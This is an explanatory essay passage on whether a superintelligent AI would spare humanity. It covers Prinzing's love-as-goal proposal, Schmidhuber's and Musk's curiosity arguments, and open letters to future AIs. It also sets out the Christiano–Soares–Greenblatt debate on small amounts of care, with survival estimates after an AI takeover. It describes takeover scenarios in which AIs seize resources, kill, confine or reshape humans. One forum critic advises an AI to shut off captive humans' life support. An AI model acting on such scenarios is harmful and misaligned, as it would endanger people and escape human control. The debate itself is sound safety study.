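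### Love as the goal of a superintelligence

In *Friendly superintelligent AI*, a paper from a 2017 conference, the philosopher Michael Prinzing proposed building love into AI some years before Hinton did. He argues that developers should make loving humanity an AI's final goal, meaning one it pursues for its own sake. He does not predict that an AI would come to love people.

His reason is that most final goals are prone to what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, in which the AI does what the goal literally says but not what was intended. An AI whose goal is to maximise human happiness might put electrodes in everybody's brain and keep people permanently stupefied with pleasure. Prinzing would specify a relationship instead. Developers would start with an AI of roughly human ability. As it became more intelligent, it would learn more about what people mean by love and what loving someone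 involves, and would treat people accordingly.

Prinzing argues that psychologists have defined love precisely enough for this. They distinguish four kinds: romantic love, attachment to a particular individual, companionate love between close friends or relatives, and compassionate love for someone in distress or need. He wants the AI to have the companionate and compassionate kinds. When asked what love is like, people in different cultures consistently mention trust, caring, honesty, friendship and respect. Being invested in the other person's well-being "for his or her own sake" seems indispensable. Participants in a 2010 study by Hegi and Bergner found it contradictory to say that one person loved another without this investment.

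An AI that loved people would not simply give them what they asked for. A father who loves his daughter wants her to flourish, and sometimes that means letting her struggle on her own. The AI also would not do whatever would maximise well-being. Someone who killed a healthy man and used his organs to save five others could not plausibly claim to have loved the man he killed.

People also want to hurt one another. Prinzing answers that the AI should love everyone equally. If you love your friends Abe and Bea equally, and Abe wants to see Bea destitute, your love for Bea will stop you from helping him. Similarly, a superintelligence that loved the leader of al-Qaeda would not destroy his enemies, because it would love them too. Where people merely wanted different things, it could give them separate places to live. A hermit could have a farming society based on barter and a hedge-fund manager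 could have a free market, on different planets if necessary.

Prinzing thinks this is more practical than the two main alternatives. Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that a superintelligence should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would agree on wanting if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Prinzing objects that working this out for eight billion people would take an astronomical amount of computing, and that neo-Nazis and their opponents would probably still not agree on much. Bostrom discussed telling the AI to discover what is morally right and do it. Prinzing expects that to lead to much the same behaviour as love, but thinks morality would be harder for an AI to learn about, because people disagree more about what is right than about what love is.

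Prinzing assumes, however, that someone has already solved the problem of getting abstract concepts into a machine. That was a large assumption in 2017, but language models have since learned to discuss love fluently, so teaching an AI the concept now looks easier than giving it love as a goal. As Yudkowsky and Soares say of filial responsibility, an AI can understand an idea exactly and care about something else. Developers can write "love humanity" in a model's instructions, but they would also need a way to train the model to love humanity, and a test of whether it does or only acts as if it does. Prinzing's proposal, which he describes as general and non-technical, includes neither.

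Prinzing's proposal also has less of an advantage over Yudkowsky's than it seems. Prinzing says that nobody has ever seen an extrapolated volition, whereas an AI could study real loving relationships. But in all of those relationships, people love a few others and favour them over strangers. Nobody has ever loved eight billion people equally, so the AI would have to work out what that would be like. It would also have to decide whom to include. Prinzing leans towards including all persons, but he recognises that this raises disputes about fetuses and animals, and suggests letting the AI find out what counts as a person.

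Love also gives the AI a reason to overrule people. In one of Prinzing's examples, Bea wants a house by the sea, and Abe, who loves her, won't help her get one if he thinks it would be bad for her. Prinzing admits that a religious zealot who converts someone by force may sincerely believe she is helping. He relies on a superintelligence to understand well-being better than the zealot does, and to know that running one's own life is an important part of well-being. If the AI gave too little weight to people running their own lives, it could treat them much as the humanoids do while sincerely believing it was helping.

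Prinzing leaves out attachment, or love for a particular individual. Attachment is the kind of love that best protects a pet, because an owner attached to an old dog will not exchange it for a younger one. Companionate love might protect living people in the same way if the AI felt it for each of them. If the AI instead loved humanity as a whole, it might be content for other humans to flourish in their place. Prinzing describes the goal both as loving humanity and as loving everyone equally, and does not discuss the difference.

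## The argument from appreciation: humans as interesting or beautiful

According to the argument from appreciation, a superintelligence with taste or curiosity would protect humans as a collector protects her paintings. The paintings may have no practical use, but she pays to insure them and shades them from the sun, and if she had to burn something to keep warm, she would burn the furniture before the paintings. The superintelligence would not have to love humans or even enjoy their company, as long as it thought the world would be less interesting or beautiful without them.

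The strongest version of this argument avoids some of the problems with the argument from affection, because appreciation seems to depend more on understanding than on inherited feelings. People who know a lot about music usually hear more in it, and scholars have learned to treasure fossils, beetles and dead languages that were no use to their ancestors. A superintelligence would understand more than any scholar, and as far as anyone knows, only humans have written symphonies. A defender can therefore hope that an AI would value people more as it became more intelligent.

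But the collector preserves paintings, and most of the painters are dead. An AI that loved human culture could likewise keep the books, films and music and let the people who made them die out. To rule this out, a defender of the argument has to claim that the AI would find people's lives beautiful as well as their works, or that it would want to see what people make next. The second reason would protect people only while they could still surprise the AI.

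The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and Elon Musk have both argued that a very intelligent AI would find people interesting, though they disagree about how long the interest would last. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would be interested at all. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, on the website for their book, they point out that chess programs win without feeling the dedication and will to win that human players need. They argue that a superintelligence could likewise test hypotheses and learn about the world without anything like fascination.

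### Schmidhuber's theory of interest

Schmidhuber's laboratory developed long short-term memory, a type of neural network that phones have used to recognise speech. He has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990 and set out the theory behind it in *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008). He thinks something is interesting while the observer is still learning to describe it more briefly.

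Compressing data means storing the same information in fewer bits (0s and 1s), and any regularity in the data helps. A film of falling apples takes up a lot of space if an observer stores every frame, but much less once the observer notices that each frame can be predicted from the two before it. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Juergen Schmidhuber described the history of science as a series of such compressions. Kepler found that the planets move in ellipses, Newton covered planets and apples with one law, and Einstein explained the observations that Newton's law got slightly wrong.

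Schmidhuber's curious machine stores everything it observes and keeps looking for ways to compress the record. It gets a reward for every bit by which the record shrinks, and it chooses the actions it predicts will bring the largest rewards.

He treats beauty and interest as different things. The fewer bits an observer needs to encode something, the more beautiful it is to that observer. Interest is the speed at which this beauty is increasing:

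I(D, O(t)) ∝ ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t

Here D is the data, O(t) is the state of the observer at time t, B is beauty and I is interest. Over one round of learning, the reward is the number of bits the observer needed before, minus the number it needs afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine watches one film of a falling apple again and again:

| What the machine has just learned | Bits it needs to store the film | Reward (bits saved) |
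|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,000 | none |
| The apple moves straight down | 600 | 400 |
| It speeds up at a steady rate | 200 | 400 |
| The air slows it slightly | 150 | 50 |
| Nothing new | 150 | 0 |

By the end, the film is as beautiful as it will ever be, but it is completely boring. The last 150 bits are random flicker and cannot be compressed. The rewards total 850 bits and could not have exceeded 1,000, because the machine cannot save more bits than it started with. A fixed record can therefore provide only a limited amount of interest.

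Schmidhuber's forecasts about AI follow the same pattern. In *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (The Hindu, 2017), he said that AIs would be "super interested in us" for as long as they did not understand life and civilisation. In the long run, he said, they would be much more interested in other AIs and would emigrate to wherever there were more resources. He told Fridman the same about life: "Once they understand it, they lose interest." After that, he expects other AIs to be their most interesting source of information.

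People keep doing new things, but on this theory, new data is interesting only if it contains regularities that the observer has not yet learned. If an AI understood people well, most of the new things they did would fit patterns it already knew. Some human behaviour might stay unpredictable for ever, but that would not keep the AI interested, because pure noise is boring too. Schmidhuber describes two machines that have nothing left to learn: one sits in the dark and can predict everything it will see, and the other faces a screen of white noise and can predict nothing.

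He adds that a curious machine loses interest in a subject when it could learn more easily about something else. So people could not hold its interest just by continuing to be slightly surprising. They would have to be more rewarding to study than anything else available to the AI, including other AIs that were inventing things no human could.

In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber gave a different reason for expecting AIs to prefer one another. He said most beings are mainly interested in others like themselves, because they can work or compete with them. Politicians, for example, are interested in other politicians, and frogs in other frogs. This may be true, but it does not follow from his theory of curiosity. A purely curious AI would prefer whatever taught it most, whether or not it resembled the AI.

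The theory gives little more support to an argument from beauty than to one from interest. A familiar thing can stay beautiful after it has become boring, but the machine then gets no reward for looking at it. Beauty also depends on what the observer is used to. Schmidhuber argues that a face seems beautiful when it is close to the average of the faces someone has seen, because the brain then has few differences to store. He argues that this is why many people prefer faces like their own. An AI that spent its time among other machines might not find humans beautiful, or it might prefer simpler humans, who would take fewer bits to describe.

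Schmidhuber also tells designers to keep the data: "If you can store the data, do not throw it away!" A machine that followed this rule would preserve its records of people, but the rule would not require it to preserve the people themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write that an AI that valued humans as part of its own history might keep a digital file of how their atoms used to be arranged. The most plausible story they know of in which humans go on living after superintelligence does not have what they consider a happy ending. In it, the AI sells a copy of this record to distant aliens, who run digital humans for their own purposes.

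Schmidhuber disagrees with them about whether a superintelligence would be curious. He told Fridman that a machine trying to solve problems of every kind would discover that curiosity was useful. In the 2008 paper he recommends building curiosity in from the start, so that the machine doesn't have to spend time discovering this. But an AI that was curious only because curiosity was useful would, unlike the collector, study people only as long as the knowledge helped it do something else. A built-in reward for learning is closer to appreciation, since the AI would want to learn for its own sake, but that reward also runs out as the AI finishes learning.

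### Protection through lack of interest

Schmidhuber is not alarmed by any of this. He told Fridman that humans would have "some sort of protection through lack of interest". Almost all the matter and energy an AI could use is in space, and by his figure the rest of the solar system receives two billion times as much sunlight as Earth. He told The Hindu that people are much smarter than frogs but have no desire to exterminate them. He told BCG that people do not kill ants just because they are smarter than ants, and that the world's ants still weigh about as much as its people.

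Ants are still plentiful, although Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that all the ants on Earth together weigh only about a fifth as much as all the people. Frogs are a worse example, since about two in five amphibian species are at risk of extinction. Schmidhuber concedes that people have accidentally wiped out many species, including some they never knew existed. This is close to what Soares fears from an indifferent AI.

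Schmidhuber's vision of the future also makes boredom look less reliable as a protection. He expects trillions of AIs of different types to compete as they spread through space. All of them would have to leave Earth alone, so a single AI that wanted its materials could be enough to end that protection. In an older email exchange, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he said that all attempts to ensure that there would be only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed". He thought the availability of physical resources would help decide which AIs multiplied, and that the survivors would later define which values were good. An AI that passed up Earth's resources would be at a slight disadvantage to one that used them. The disadvantage would be tiny once the AIs had the rest of the solar system, but it could matter more at first, because they will start out on Earth.

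### Musk's curious AI

Musk expects a curious AI to stay interested in people. He made his fullest case for this in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison. xAI's stated mission is to understand the universe, and Musk thinks everything else he wants follows from that mission. He argues that a mind must exist and be curious to understand the universe, so an AI with this mission will want intelligence to spread and last. It will also be curious about where humanity is going, so it will want humanity to continue. Musk said that he loves Mars but that it is "kind of boring" compared with Earth because it is a bunch of rocks.

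Elon Musk told the Indian podcaster Nikhil Kamath in late 2025 that the three most important things for AI were truth, beauty and curiosity. Beauty comes closest to the art-lover analogy, but an AI's appreciation of beauty would protect people only if it found them beautiful.

Patel doubted that a love of truth would do much to protect people either. Physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union sought the truth about physics, he said, and nobody would have wanted them to become more and more powerful. Musk answered that a scientist stuck in a system will do physics within it. But that supports Patel's point, since such scientists could discover a great deal while serving terrible governments. An AI could likewise be right about everything in physics and not care whether humans lived.

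The remaining argument is that an AI would keep humans out of curiosity. Patel asked whether humans were the most interesting collection of atoms, and Musk replied, "But we're more interesting than rocks." Patel said that people were still less interesting than what an AI could turn them into, and asked why it would not prefer robots.

Musk answered that understanding needs variety as well as quantity, and that many copies of the same robot would teach an AI little. By eliminating humanity, it would gain a minuscule number of extra robots and lose the information associated with humans, including any chance of seeing how they might evolve. Only the point about information concerns curiosity. The point about numbers is that an AI would give up little by sparing humanity, which someone who makes the small-care argument could accept without supposing that people are interesting.

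In his commentary, Zvi Mowshowitz asked why an AI that cared about variety would not "make the AIs be different from each other." Patel had already suggested during the interview that an AI could make a million kinds of robot, although he allowed that it might keep humans as well. Musk had compared humanity with rocks and with identical robots, and people are easily more interesting than either. Mowshowitz argues that an AI trying to make the universe as interesting as possible would compare people with the best alternative it could think of.

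Mowshowitz also noticed that Musk moves between two goals for AI. An AI that wanted to understand the universe might be glad to simplify it, and the easiest way to settle the question of humanity's future would be to end humanity. If the AI instead wanted to watch interesting things, it would have a reason to keep people but also to alter them. Mowshowitz doubted that people would enjoy life after an AI had optimised them to be interesting to it. His doubt is supported by human taste, since novelists and newspaper editors looking for something interesting seldom choose contented people. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise think the outcome would probably be horrible if an AI found something like humans the most fascinating thing possible.

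The best part of Musk's reply survives these objections. If an AI wanted to know what the species that built it would have done next, it could not find out by studying invented species, however varied. But it might need only a few people to find out, or it might work out the answer from its records, and it might one day be satisfied that it knew.

### What happened to the chimpanzees

Patel also objected that humans are trying to understand the universe too, yet they are not helping chimpanzees to expand. Musk pointed out that people have set up protected zones for chimpanzees and chosen not to exterminate them. When Patel asked whether that was the best humans could hope for, Musk said that Grok, xAI's chatbot, would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would remind it of its origins: "Hey, Grok, that's your daddy." This reply appeals to a child's gratitude rather than to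 curiosity.

By the autumn Musk was making the chimpanzee comparison himself. He discussed superintelligence on Walter Isaacson's programme The Builders, which aired on 20 October 2026. According to *马斯克发出惊人预言：未来AI看人类就像看黑猩猩* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he said that people do not usually interfere with chimpanzees in the forest, and that a future AI might have just as little interest in controlling people. This is close to Schmidhuber's idea that AI's lack of interest in humans would protect them. But Musk also said that a curious AI might prefer to see humanity keep developing and reach other planets.

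A fuller Chinese version of the conversation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), adds that such an AI would regard human civilisation as a valuable sample of evolution, richer in information than a dead universe. Isaacson asked whether staying rich in information was therefore a survival strategy, and Musk agreed that one could conclude that. He added that if the world were a simulation, dull simulations would probably be ended first.

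A biologist who wants to study a species needs enough animals to keep it going, in conditions that suit the research, but has no scientific reason to help it settle new continents. If humans survived as a sample for study, they might live much as chimpanzees do in a reserve, which is less than Musk promised Patel in February.

Musk has not abandoned the argument. In an interview with The Economist in July 2026, according to a transcript on Cockatoo, he said that the most important thing for AI safety was making AI as truth-seeking and curious as possible, in which case "I think it will foster humanity". But on 1 December he suggested something different to Tablet magazine. According to 虎嗅网's version of the interview, he hoped that superintelligence would guard humans, and proposed that developers could give it the goal of maximising humanity's overall freedom of action. People would not have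 to be interesting to benefit from that goal, but developers would first have to solve alignment, which an AI's natural curiosity about humans was supposed to make easier.

Musk told Isaacson that he could not stop the industry and would rather take part than watch. Rob Bensinger, whom Mowshowitz quotes, rejects the idea that people's only chance is to seem worth keeping. He says people can still call for an international ban on developing superintelligence.

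### Letters to future AIs

According to 虎嗅网's summary of Musk's conversation with Isaacson, a superintelligence that learned from texts full of machines destroying humanity might absorb the same hostility. A few people have tried to counter such texts by writing open letters to future AIs. Alexey Turchin, who studies catastrophic risks, wrote one in 2018. James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller posted another on the forum LessWrong in 2023, and Chakrabarti (2025) revised it, keeping some sections word for word.

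The revised letter begins, "Please spare humanity." Chakrabarti assumes that the AI neither loves nor hates people, and tries to give it reasons that do not depend on siding with humans. Many of these are warnings. The AI might be in a simulation that tests its intentions, its makers might have set a trap, or aliens might refuse to trust a machine that had wiped out its creators. Chakrabarti wants the letter to end up in training data, but admits the project is probably "quixotic".

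Several of Chakrabarti's other reasons appeal to humanity's uniqueness. Information that someone can interpret seems rare in the observable universe but abundant on Earth. Humans are the only beings known to create meaning, other than perhaps the AI and its immediate predecessors. Their way of thinking might complement the AI's own, and having studied them would help if it ever met another biological species. Most people never produce anything that would astonish a superintelligence, but Chakrabarti replies that billions of them sustain the civilisation and supply the genes that make possible the few who have dramatically new ideas.

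Chakrabarti also argues in the letter that as the AI's computing power grows, it will discover a great deal, possibly including a reason to want humans. It could try to recreate them then, but this would probably take a lot of resources, and the new humans would be less inclined to trust it. He therefore asks the AI to keep its options open, or at least to make sure first that it can restore the Earth to how it was.

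This is a sensible kind of argument, but its strength depends on numbers that nobody has. Let K be the cost of keeping people until the AI knows whether it wants them, R the cost of recreating them and p the chance that it will want them. Leaving trust aside, keeping people is worthwhile if

K < p × R

If the AI thought there was one chance in a hundred that it would want humans, keeping them would be worthwhile only if it took less than a hundredth of the resources needed to recreate them. If it could not recreate them, R would become the value of whatever it had lost. But K rises with the number of people the AI keeps, while p and R hardly change. Unless each person takes almost no resources to keep, the AI would therefore do better by this calculation to keep a small colony than to keep eight billion people.

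A critic replied to the 2023 letter on the same forum, also writing to the AI, and made this point with three-toed sloths. A few thousand sloths would be enough to conserve the species, so there is no need for a billion. The critic advised the AI to keep a few thousand humans in a space habitat, where it could shut off the life support if they caused trouble. The critic doubted that human art would help them much, because even the greatest composers would seem feeble to a far superior mind. The critic thought people might impress a machine by being reliably kind when it required sacrifice, but saw little sign of this in their history.

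Most of the reasons in the letters concern what humans might be useful for, so an AI that accepted them would keep people in case they proved useful. Chakrabarti grants that a superintelligence would probably already know the arguments and be able to refute them. A letter might have more effect while an AI was still learning its values from its training text, but it would be a tiny part of that text.

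## The argument that a very small amount of care would be enough

Whether an AI would keep eight billion people or a small colony depends largely on how many resources each person would take. Paul Christiano thinks it would take so few that an AI would keep humanity alive even if it cared only slightly about whether everyone died. He made this argument in a long comment under Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* and developed it in a second exchange with Soares later in 2023.

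Christiano disputes the claim that an AI takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. He still thinks a takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, and that letting one happen would probably be a mistake even if it killed far fewer.

### What sparing humanity would cost

Christiano first complained that Soares had not put numbers on his case. His own guess is that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, mostly by saving time. An AI that built factories and power plants as fast as it could would wreck the climate and kill many people as a side effect. Keeping the Earth liveable would slow it down by closer to a month than a year. That delay would put a few more distant galaxies out of reach, but hardly any compared with the total. The energy in the biosphere, which Soares had stressed, is tiny compared with what the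 AI would gain by avoiding the delay.

To show how little a trillionth is, Christiano applied the same fraction to the world economy, which produces roughly $100 trillion a year. A trillionth of that is $100 a year from everyone on Earth put together, and a billionth is $100,000, about one good salary. He thinks most societies would willingly spend much more than $100 a year on goals they barely care about, such as helping aliens, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

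Yudkowsky used a similarly tiny figure to argue for the opposite conclusion in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). The Earth's radius is about 6,370 km and its distance from the Sun is about 150 million km. The share of sunlight that it intercepts is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere that size around the Sun:

πR² / 4πd² = 6,370² / (4 × 150,000,000²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

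An AI that enclosed the Sun in energy collectors but left a gap for the Earth would give up the small share of the Sun's energy that reaches the Earth. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, had about $170 billion when Yudkowsky wrote, and the same share of his fortune is $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault could easily send you $77 "if he wanted to", but will not do so just because he is rich.

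Yudkowsky also doesn't think people could buy the sunlight. He compares this to trying to get $77 from Arnault by selling him an Oreo, when Arnault can buy Oreos more cheaply elsewhere. People would have to produce more with the sunlight, by the AI's standards, than the AI could.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, has since covered the argument more fully in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks leaving the Earth undamaged would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. Moving people into shelters while the AI boiled the oceans would take less, and scanning their brains and running them as software, known in this debate as uploading, would take less still. The last row of the table uses Yudkowsky's figure of 100 watts for a human body.

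| What the AI preserves | Share it gives up | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth, undamaged (Greenblatt) | under 10⁻⁹ of all it could ever reach | under $170 |
| The Earth's sunlight (Yudkowsky) | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output | $77 |
| People as uploads (Greenblatt) | about 10⁻¹² of all it could ever reach | 17 cents |
| Power for eight billion human bodies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output | under a twentieth of a cent |

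The sunlight figures are shares of a single star's output, but an AI might control billions of galaxies. Greenblatt estimates that giving people a whole star would eventually take far less than 10⁻²⁰ of such an AI's resources. For a patient AI, the main drawback is the initial delay while it builds shelters and rounds people up.

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that saving humanity would take only a tiny fraction of an advanced AI's resources, but they disagree about whether the AI would want to use any of them for that.

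### When a small amount of care is enough

Let c be the share of its resources that an AI would lose by sparing people, and let w be the largest share it would give up to keep them alive. It spares them if

w > c

Suppose c is a billionth, the top of Christiano's range. An AI willing to give up a millionth of its resources would spare people, since that is a thousand times what sparing them requires. An AI willing to give up only a trillionth would let everyone die, even though it would rather they lived. For a completely indifferent AI, w is zero, so it would not spare people however small c was.

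The condition treats care as a willingness to give up a certain share of resources, but an agent may give up nothing for a mild preference. A commenter on Greenblatt's post gave the example of someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. This person just buys peaches rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples.

Two AIs could both be said to care slightly about people, yet only one of them might spare us. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI can reach a billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each, and that sparing people would mean giving up one galaxy. If the AI values humanity as much as a thousand stars, it will let people die, because saving them would mean giving up a hundred billion. If it reserves a millionth of whatever it owns for people's benefit, it will have a thousand galaxies set aside for them and can easily use one to spare them.

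Greenblatt replied that by slight care he means a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources. He accepts that an AI concerned only with how matter ends up arranged would not keep people. But he doubts that even fairly utilitarian humans would kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy, so he thinks slight care is a natural attitude. Another commenter thought such care was a quirk of human minds that would make a superintelligence much less capable.

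This dispute is a problem for the $100 comparison, because people have never had to decide whether to give up a galaxy for a cause they barely care about. Their willingness to give away a trillionth of a modest budget is weak evidence that an AI would give away a trillionth of an immense one.

### Why an AI might care at all

Christiano argues that an AI's preferences will probably be messy. In his first comment, he wrote that there are many ways to care a little about "a civilization that created you", and that he knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that would let anyone be confident an AI wouldn't care even that much. He gave more reasons in the thread under Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free* (2023).

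People are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed. By Christiano's estimate, they would collectively devote more than a millionth of their resources to protecting what weaker creatures want, even though this kindness evolved without any deliberate effort to produce it. If an AI's preferences, like people's, consist of a great many loosely related parts, it would be surprising if less than a trillionth of them were kind. Training would not remove such slight kindness, because the kindness would hardly ever affect the AI's performance.

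Yudkowsky explains human kindness by the peculiarities of human history. As Christiano summarises him, people needed to trade favours, used empathy to predict one another and were not clever enough to keep exact track of who was related to whom. But Christiano counts about ten such factors and takes this as evidence that kindness has many possible causes, and that other minds will probably have some of their own. Developers already train AI to imitate people known to be kind, and they expect it to seem kind too.

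A sceptic could object that people ask whether AI would be kind only because they happen to be kind. Christiano replies that any species that built a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind to it, even if the species was not kind itself. The objection is a stronger one against the art-lover analogy. Christiano thinks it would work against someone who expected AI to like art because humans do, since a species without art would never have asked whether AI would like it.

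Soares summed up the argument as starting with a chance of around 50% that an AI would care, because kindness has appeared once, then perhaps falling to 10% once someone points out how unusual human history was, but not to 0.1%. That seems a fair reading of a single example, which gives people reason to doubt that an AI would certainly be indifferent, but not to expect that it would care.

### Caring slightly in the wrong way

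Soares's main reply is that very few ways of caring about people would leave them alive and well. He says that if he could satisfy the preferences of every fish for $5, he might do it. But if he could instead spend the $5 on satisfying them in a way that eventually led the fish to learn "the meaning of friendship", he would choose that. An AI that cared slightly about people might likewise prefer some alternative close to preserving them. He therefore thinks even a tiny amount of the right kind of concern would be hard to instil.

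Christiano answered that if normal people tried to help creatures who hated the help, they would try something else. He imagined a weaker species waiting for humans to arrive. One of its members hopes the humans will leave them a trillionth of the universe, while another expects the humans to transform them in a way as bad as murder. Christiano thinks the first is more likely to be right, because people who try to respect others' preferences usually respect their independence too.

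Soares replied that the creatures' wishes might not be consistent. They could agree to each small change and end up in a state they would have rejected at the start. However, he said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI with more or less random goals would keep people and warp them instead of killing them. People would survive in that case, but the outcome would hardly be kind.

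Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the exchange took place, doubted that an AI's kindness would still mean the same thing once the AI had thought about it long enough. He compared kindness to ancient people's concern for the gods of the sky. Their descendants stopped doing anything for those gods because they no longer believed in them, not because they had become callous. An AI might similarly stop believing that "what humans want" described anything real.

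Another participant replied that an AI with any kindness would steer its own development towards something recognisably kind, much as the mothers in Hinton's analogy would refuse to give up their maternal instinct. Habryka answered that the AI could find this process perfectly acceptable while he would still be horrified by it.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe several ways in which slight care could go wrong in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on the website for their book. They imagine an AI that picks up a faint preference for "free people getting what they want". Depending on how it understood those words, it might do any of the following:

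- It grants every wish within a small budget of energy and matter, and humanity dies the first time someone wishes for that.
- It separates people so that they cannot kill one another and then grants their wishes, and all but the most careful ruin their minds or their lives.
- It builds a small world that satisfies people's apparent desires, including their desires for spite and revenge.
- It governs people by the values of the 2020s, even after they have spent tens of thousands of years growing wiser.
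- It lets people change, but steers them towards its own strange tastes.
- It counts nearly all living things as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.
- It turns everyone's brain into software to save space, and the first person to master the simulated world becomes its dictator for ever.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples, not predictions, and expect that an AI would never come to care in any of these ways. They add that an AI's preferences would interfere with one another. People who want to conserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to alter humans. An AI with some human values would therefore not behave like a good person with few resources. For example, if it lacked only the value people place on novelty, it might repeat the same "best" day forever.

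Most of the outcomes in the list leave some people alive, at least for a while, so the list is a better argument that their lives would go badly than that they would die. It also depends on the AI going ahead without checking what people thought of the result, which Christiano doubts would happen.

A participant in the 2023 thread suggested that if a trillionth of an AI's preferences could be kind, the AI could also devote another trillionth to enjoying its enemies' suffering or its power over others. The participant thought it might be better to die than to find out what an AI with such a mixture would do with people. Christiano agreed that an AI could easily care about humans in ways that conflicted with what they wanted, and denied only that it would be indifferent. But if an AI needs few resources to keep people alive, it also needs few to keep them alive and mistreat them, so a faint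 cruelty might be enough to make their lives terrible.

### Other ways people could die

In his first comment, Christiano gave other reasons why people might die, each of which he considered more likely than an AI killing them for their resources because it did not care about them at all. He thought the most likely was a war between AIs. An AI that gets a few days ahead of its rivals may end up with a much larger share, even though AIs as a group gain almost nothing by all expanding a few days sooner. Sparing people could then mean giving up, say, a tenth of what the AI hoped to win instead of a billionth, and a slight concern for people would no longer be enough to save them.

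A weak AI might also kill many people while taking over. It might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threats, or have no other way to make sure they were harmless. Finally, an AI might want something that conflicted with people's survival. It might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, be too impatient to accept a delay, or dislike humans.

Soares did not expect long wars over resources, because he thought a single AI was likely to gain a decisive lead quickly. He also argued that people would be harder to monitor than to kill. A commenter replied that even several superintelligent guards for each person would use little compared with the food and energy that person needed. That seems right for an AI that already controls the solar system, but not for one still fighting for control.

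Greenblatt adds that an AI might want to save people but never get round to it. He notes that humans and their organisations are very bad at pursuing goals that need few resources but matter extremely little to them. He thinks a superintelligence in the middle of a huge industrial expansion might do better, but he doesn't rule out the same failure.

### Estimates of survival after an AI takeover

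Several people in this debate have put numbers on what they expect to happen if AIs whose goals conflict with people's take over. The estimates below therefore don't measure the overall danger from AI.

| Who and when | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | 50% chance that billions of people die |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | 50% chance that more than 99% of people die, including a 33% chance that everyone does |
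| Greenblatt, later revision | 40% chance that more than half of people die, including a 20% chance that more than 99% do |
| Greenblatt, September 2025 | 25% chance that everyone dies; on average, about half of people die |

Greenblatt posted his first two sets of figures in the thread under Soares's post and called the original ones "extremely rough". In 2025 he showed how he arrived at his numbers. He thought there was an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive and a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. Together these give a chance of about 70% that people would be safe from the AIs' industrial expansion:

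0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

He then made some adjustments, for example because the AIs might care a great deal or might not want to expand quickly. That left a 15% chance that the expansion would kill everyone. He added about four percentage points for AIs that actively wanted people dead, or wanted to alter them so much that it amounted to death, and about five for the takeover itself, which gives roughly 25%. If humanity survived, he expected about 35% of people to die anyway. The average share of people who die is therefore

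0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51

The result depends heavily on the estimated 85% chance that AIs would care even a little. One commenter on the post put that chance at no more than 10 to 15%. Using 15% lowers the chance that a slight motive exists and is enough from 68% to 12%.

Greenblatt's 85% also includes reasons other than care. An AI might keep people because someone else would reward it for doing so, such as aliens it met later who valued humans. Christiano had suggested that if people kept control of AI elsewhere, they could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had won and reward the ones that behaved kindly. An AI that could not tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a reason to spare people. Soares agreed it was plausible that an AI would sell stored human minds to aliens, but he did not think people meant this when they asked whether AI would leave them alone.

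In later comments Greenblatt, one of the best-known defenders of the small-care argument, gave only about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He therefore thought it more likely than not that they would lack the care the argument requires. He gave about a 75% chance that trade would give them a reason to spend that much, provided they took such trades seriously. He had also become a little less optimistic, and saw a 35% chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of people or do something equally bad to them.

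*John Clark Levin's Shortform*, apparently by Levin himself, gave a more pessimistic reply in 2026. It estimated that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average, and argued that either nearly everyone or hardly anyone would die. If an AI began to boil the oceans, people would fight back, and the AI would either lose or decide to exterminate them. Plane accidents follow a similar pattern, since most kill nobody, and about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board. If this is right, an AI's slight reluctance to kill people would not protect them once they fought back.

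In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI would kill everyone, but they give no percentage. Soares was less emphatic in his second exchange with Christiano. He said he had not really tried to work out how confident he was that people would simply end up dead, and was not sure he would go above 90%.

None of these figures is based on measurements, and Greenblatt calls his own notes "pretty low-effort". The largest disagreement is about how ordinary training affects an AI's preferences. Greenblatt thinks an AI is reasonably likely to end up with a small preference for respecting people's wishes, even if developers do only the alignment work that makes commercial sense. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such a preference would appear, or that it would last if it did.

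## Whether AI systems come to care about people: evidence from current models

Greenblatt and Yudkowsky are arguing about AI systems that don't exist yet, but both make claims about how ordinary training affects an AI's preferences, and researchers can study that in current models.

### How training could make a model care

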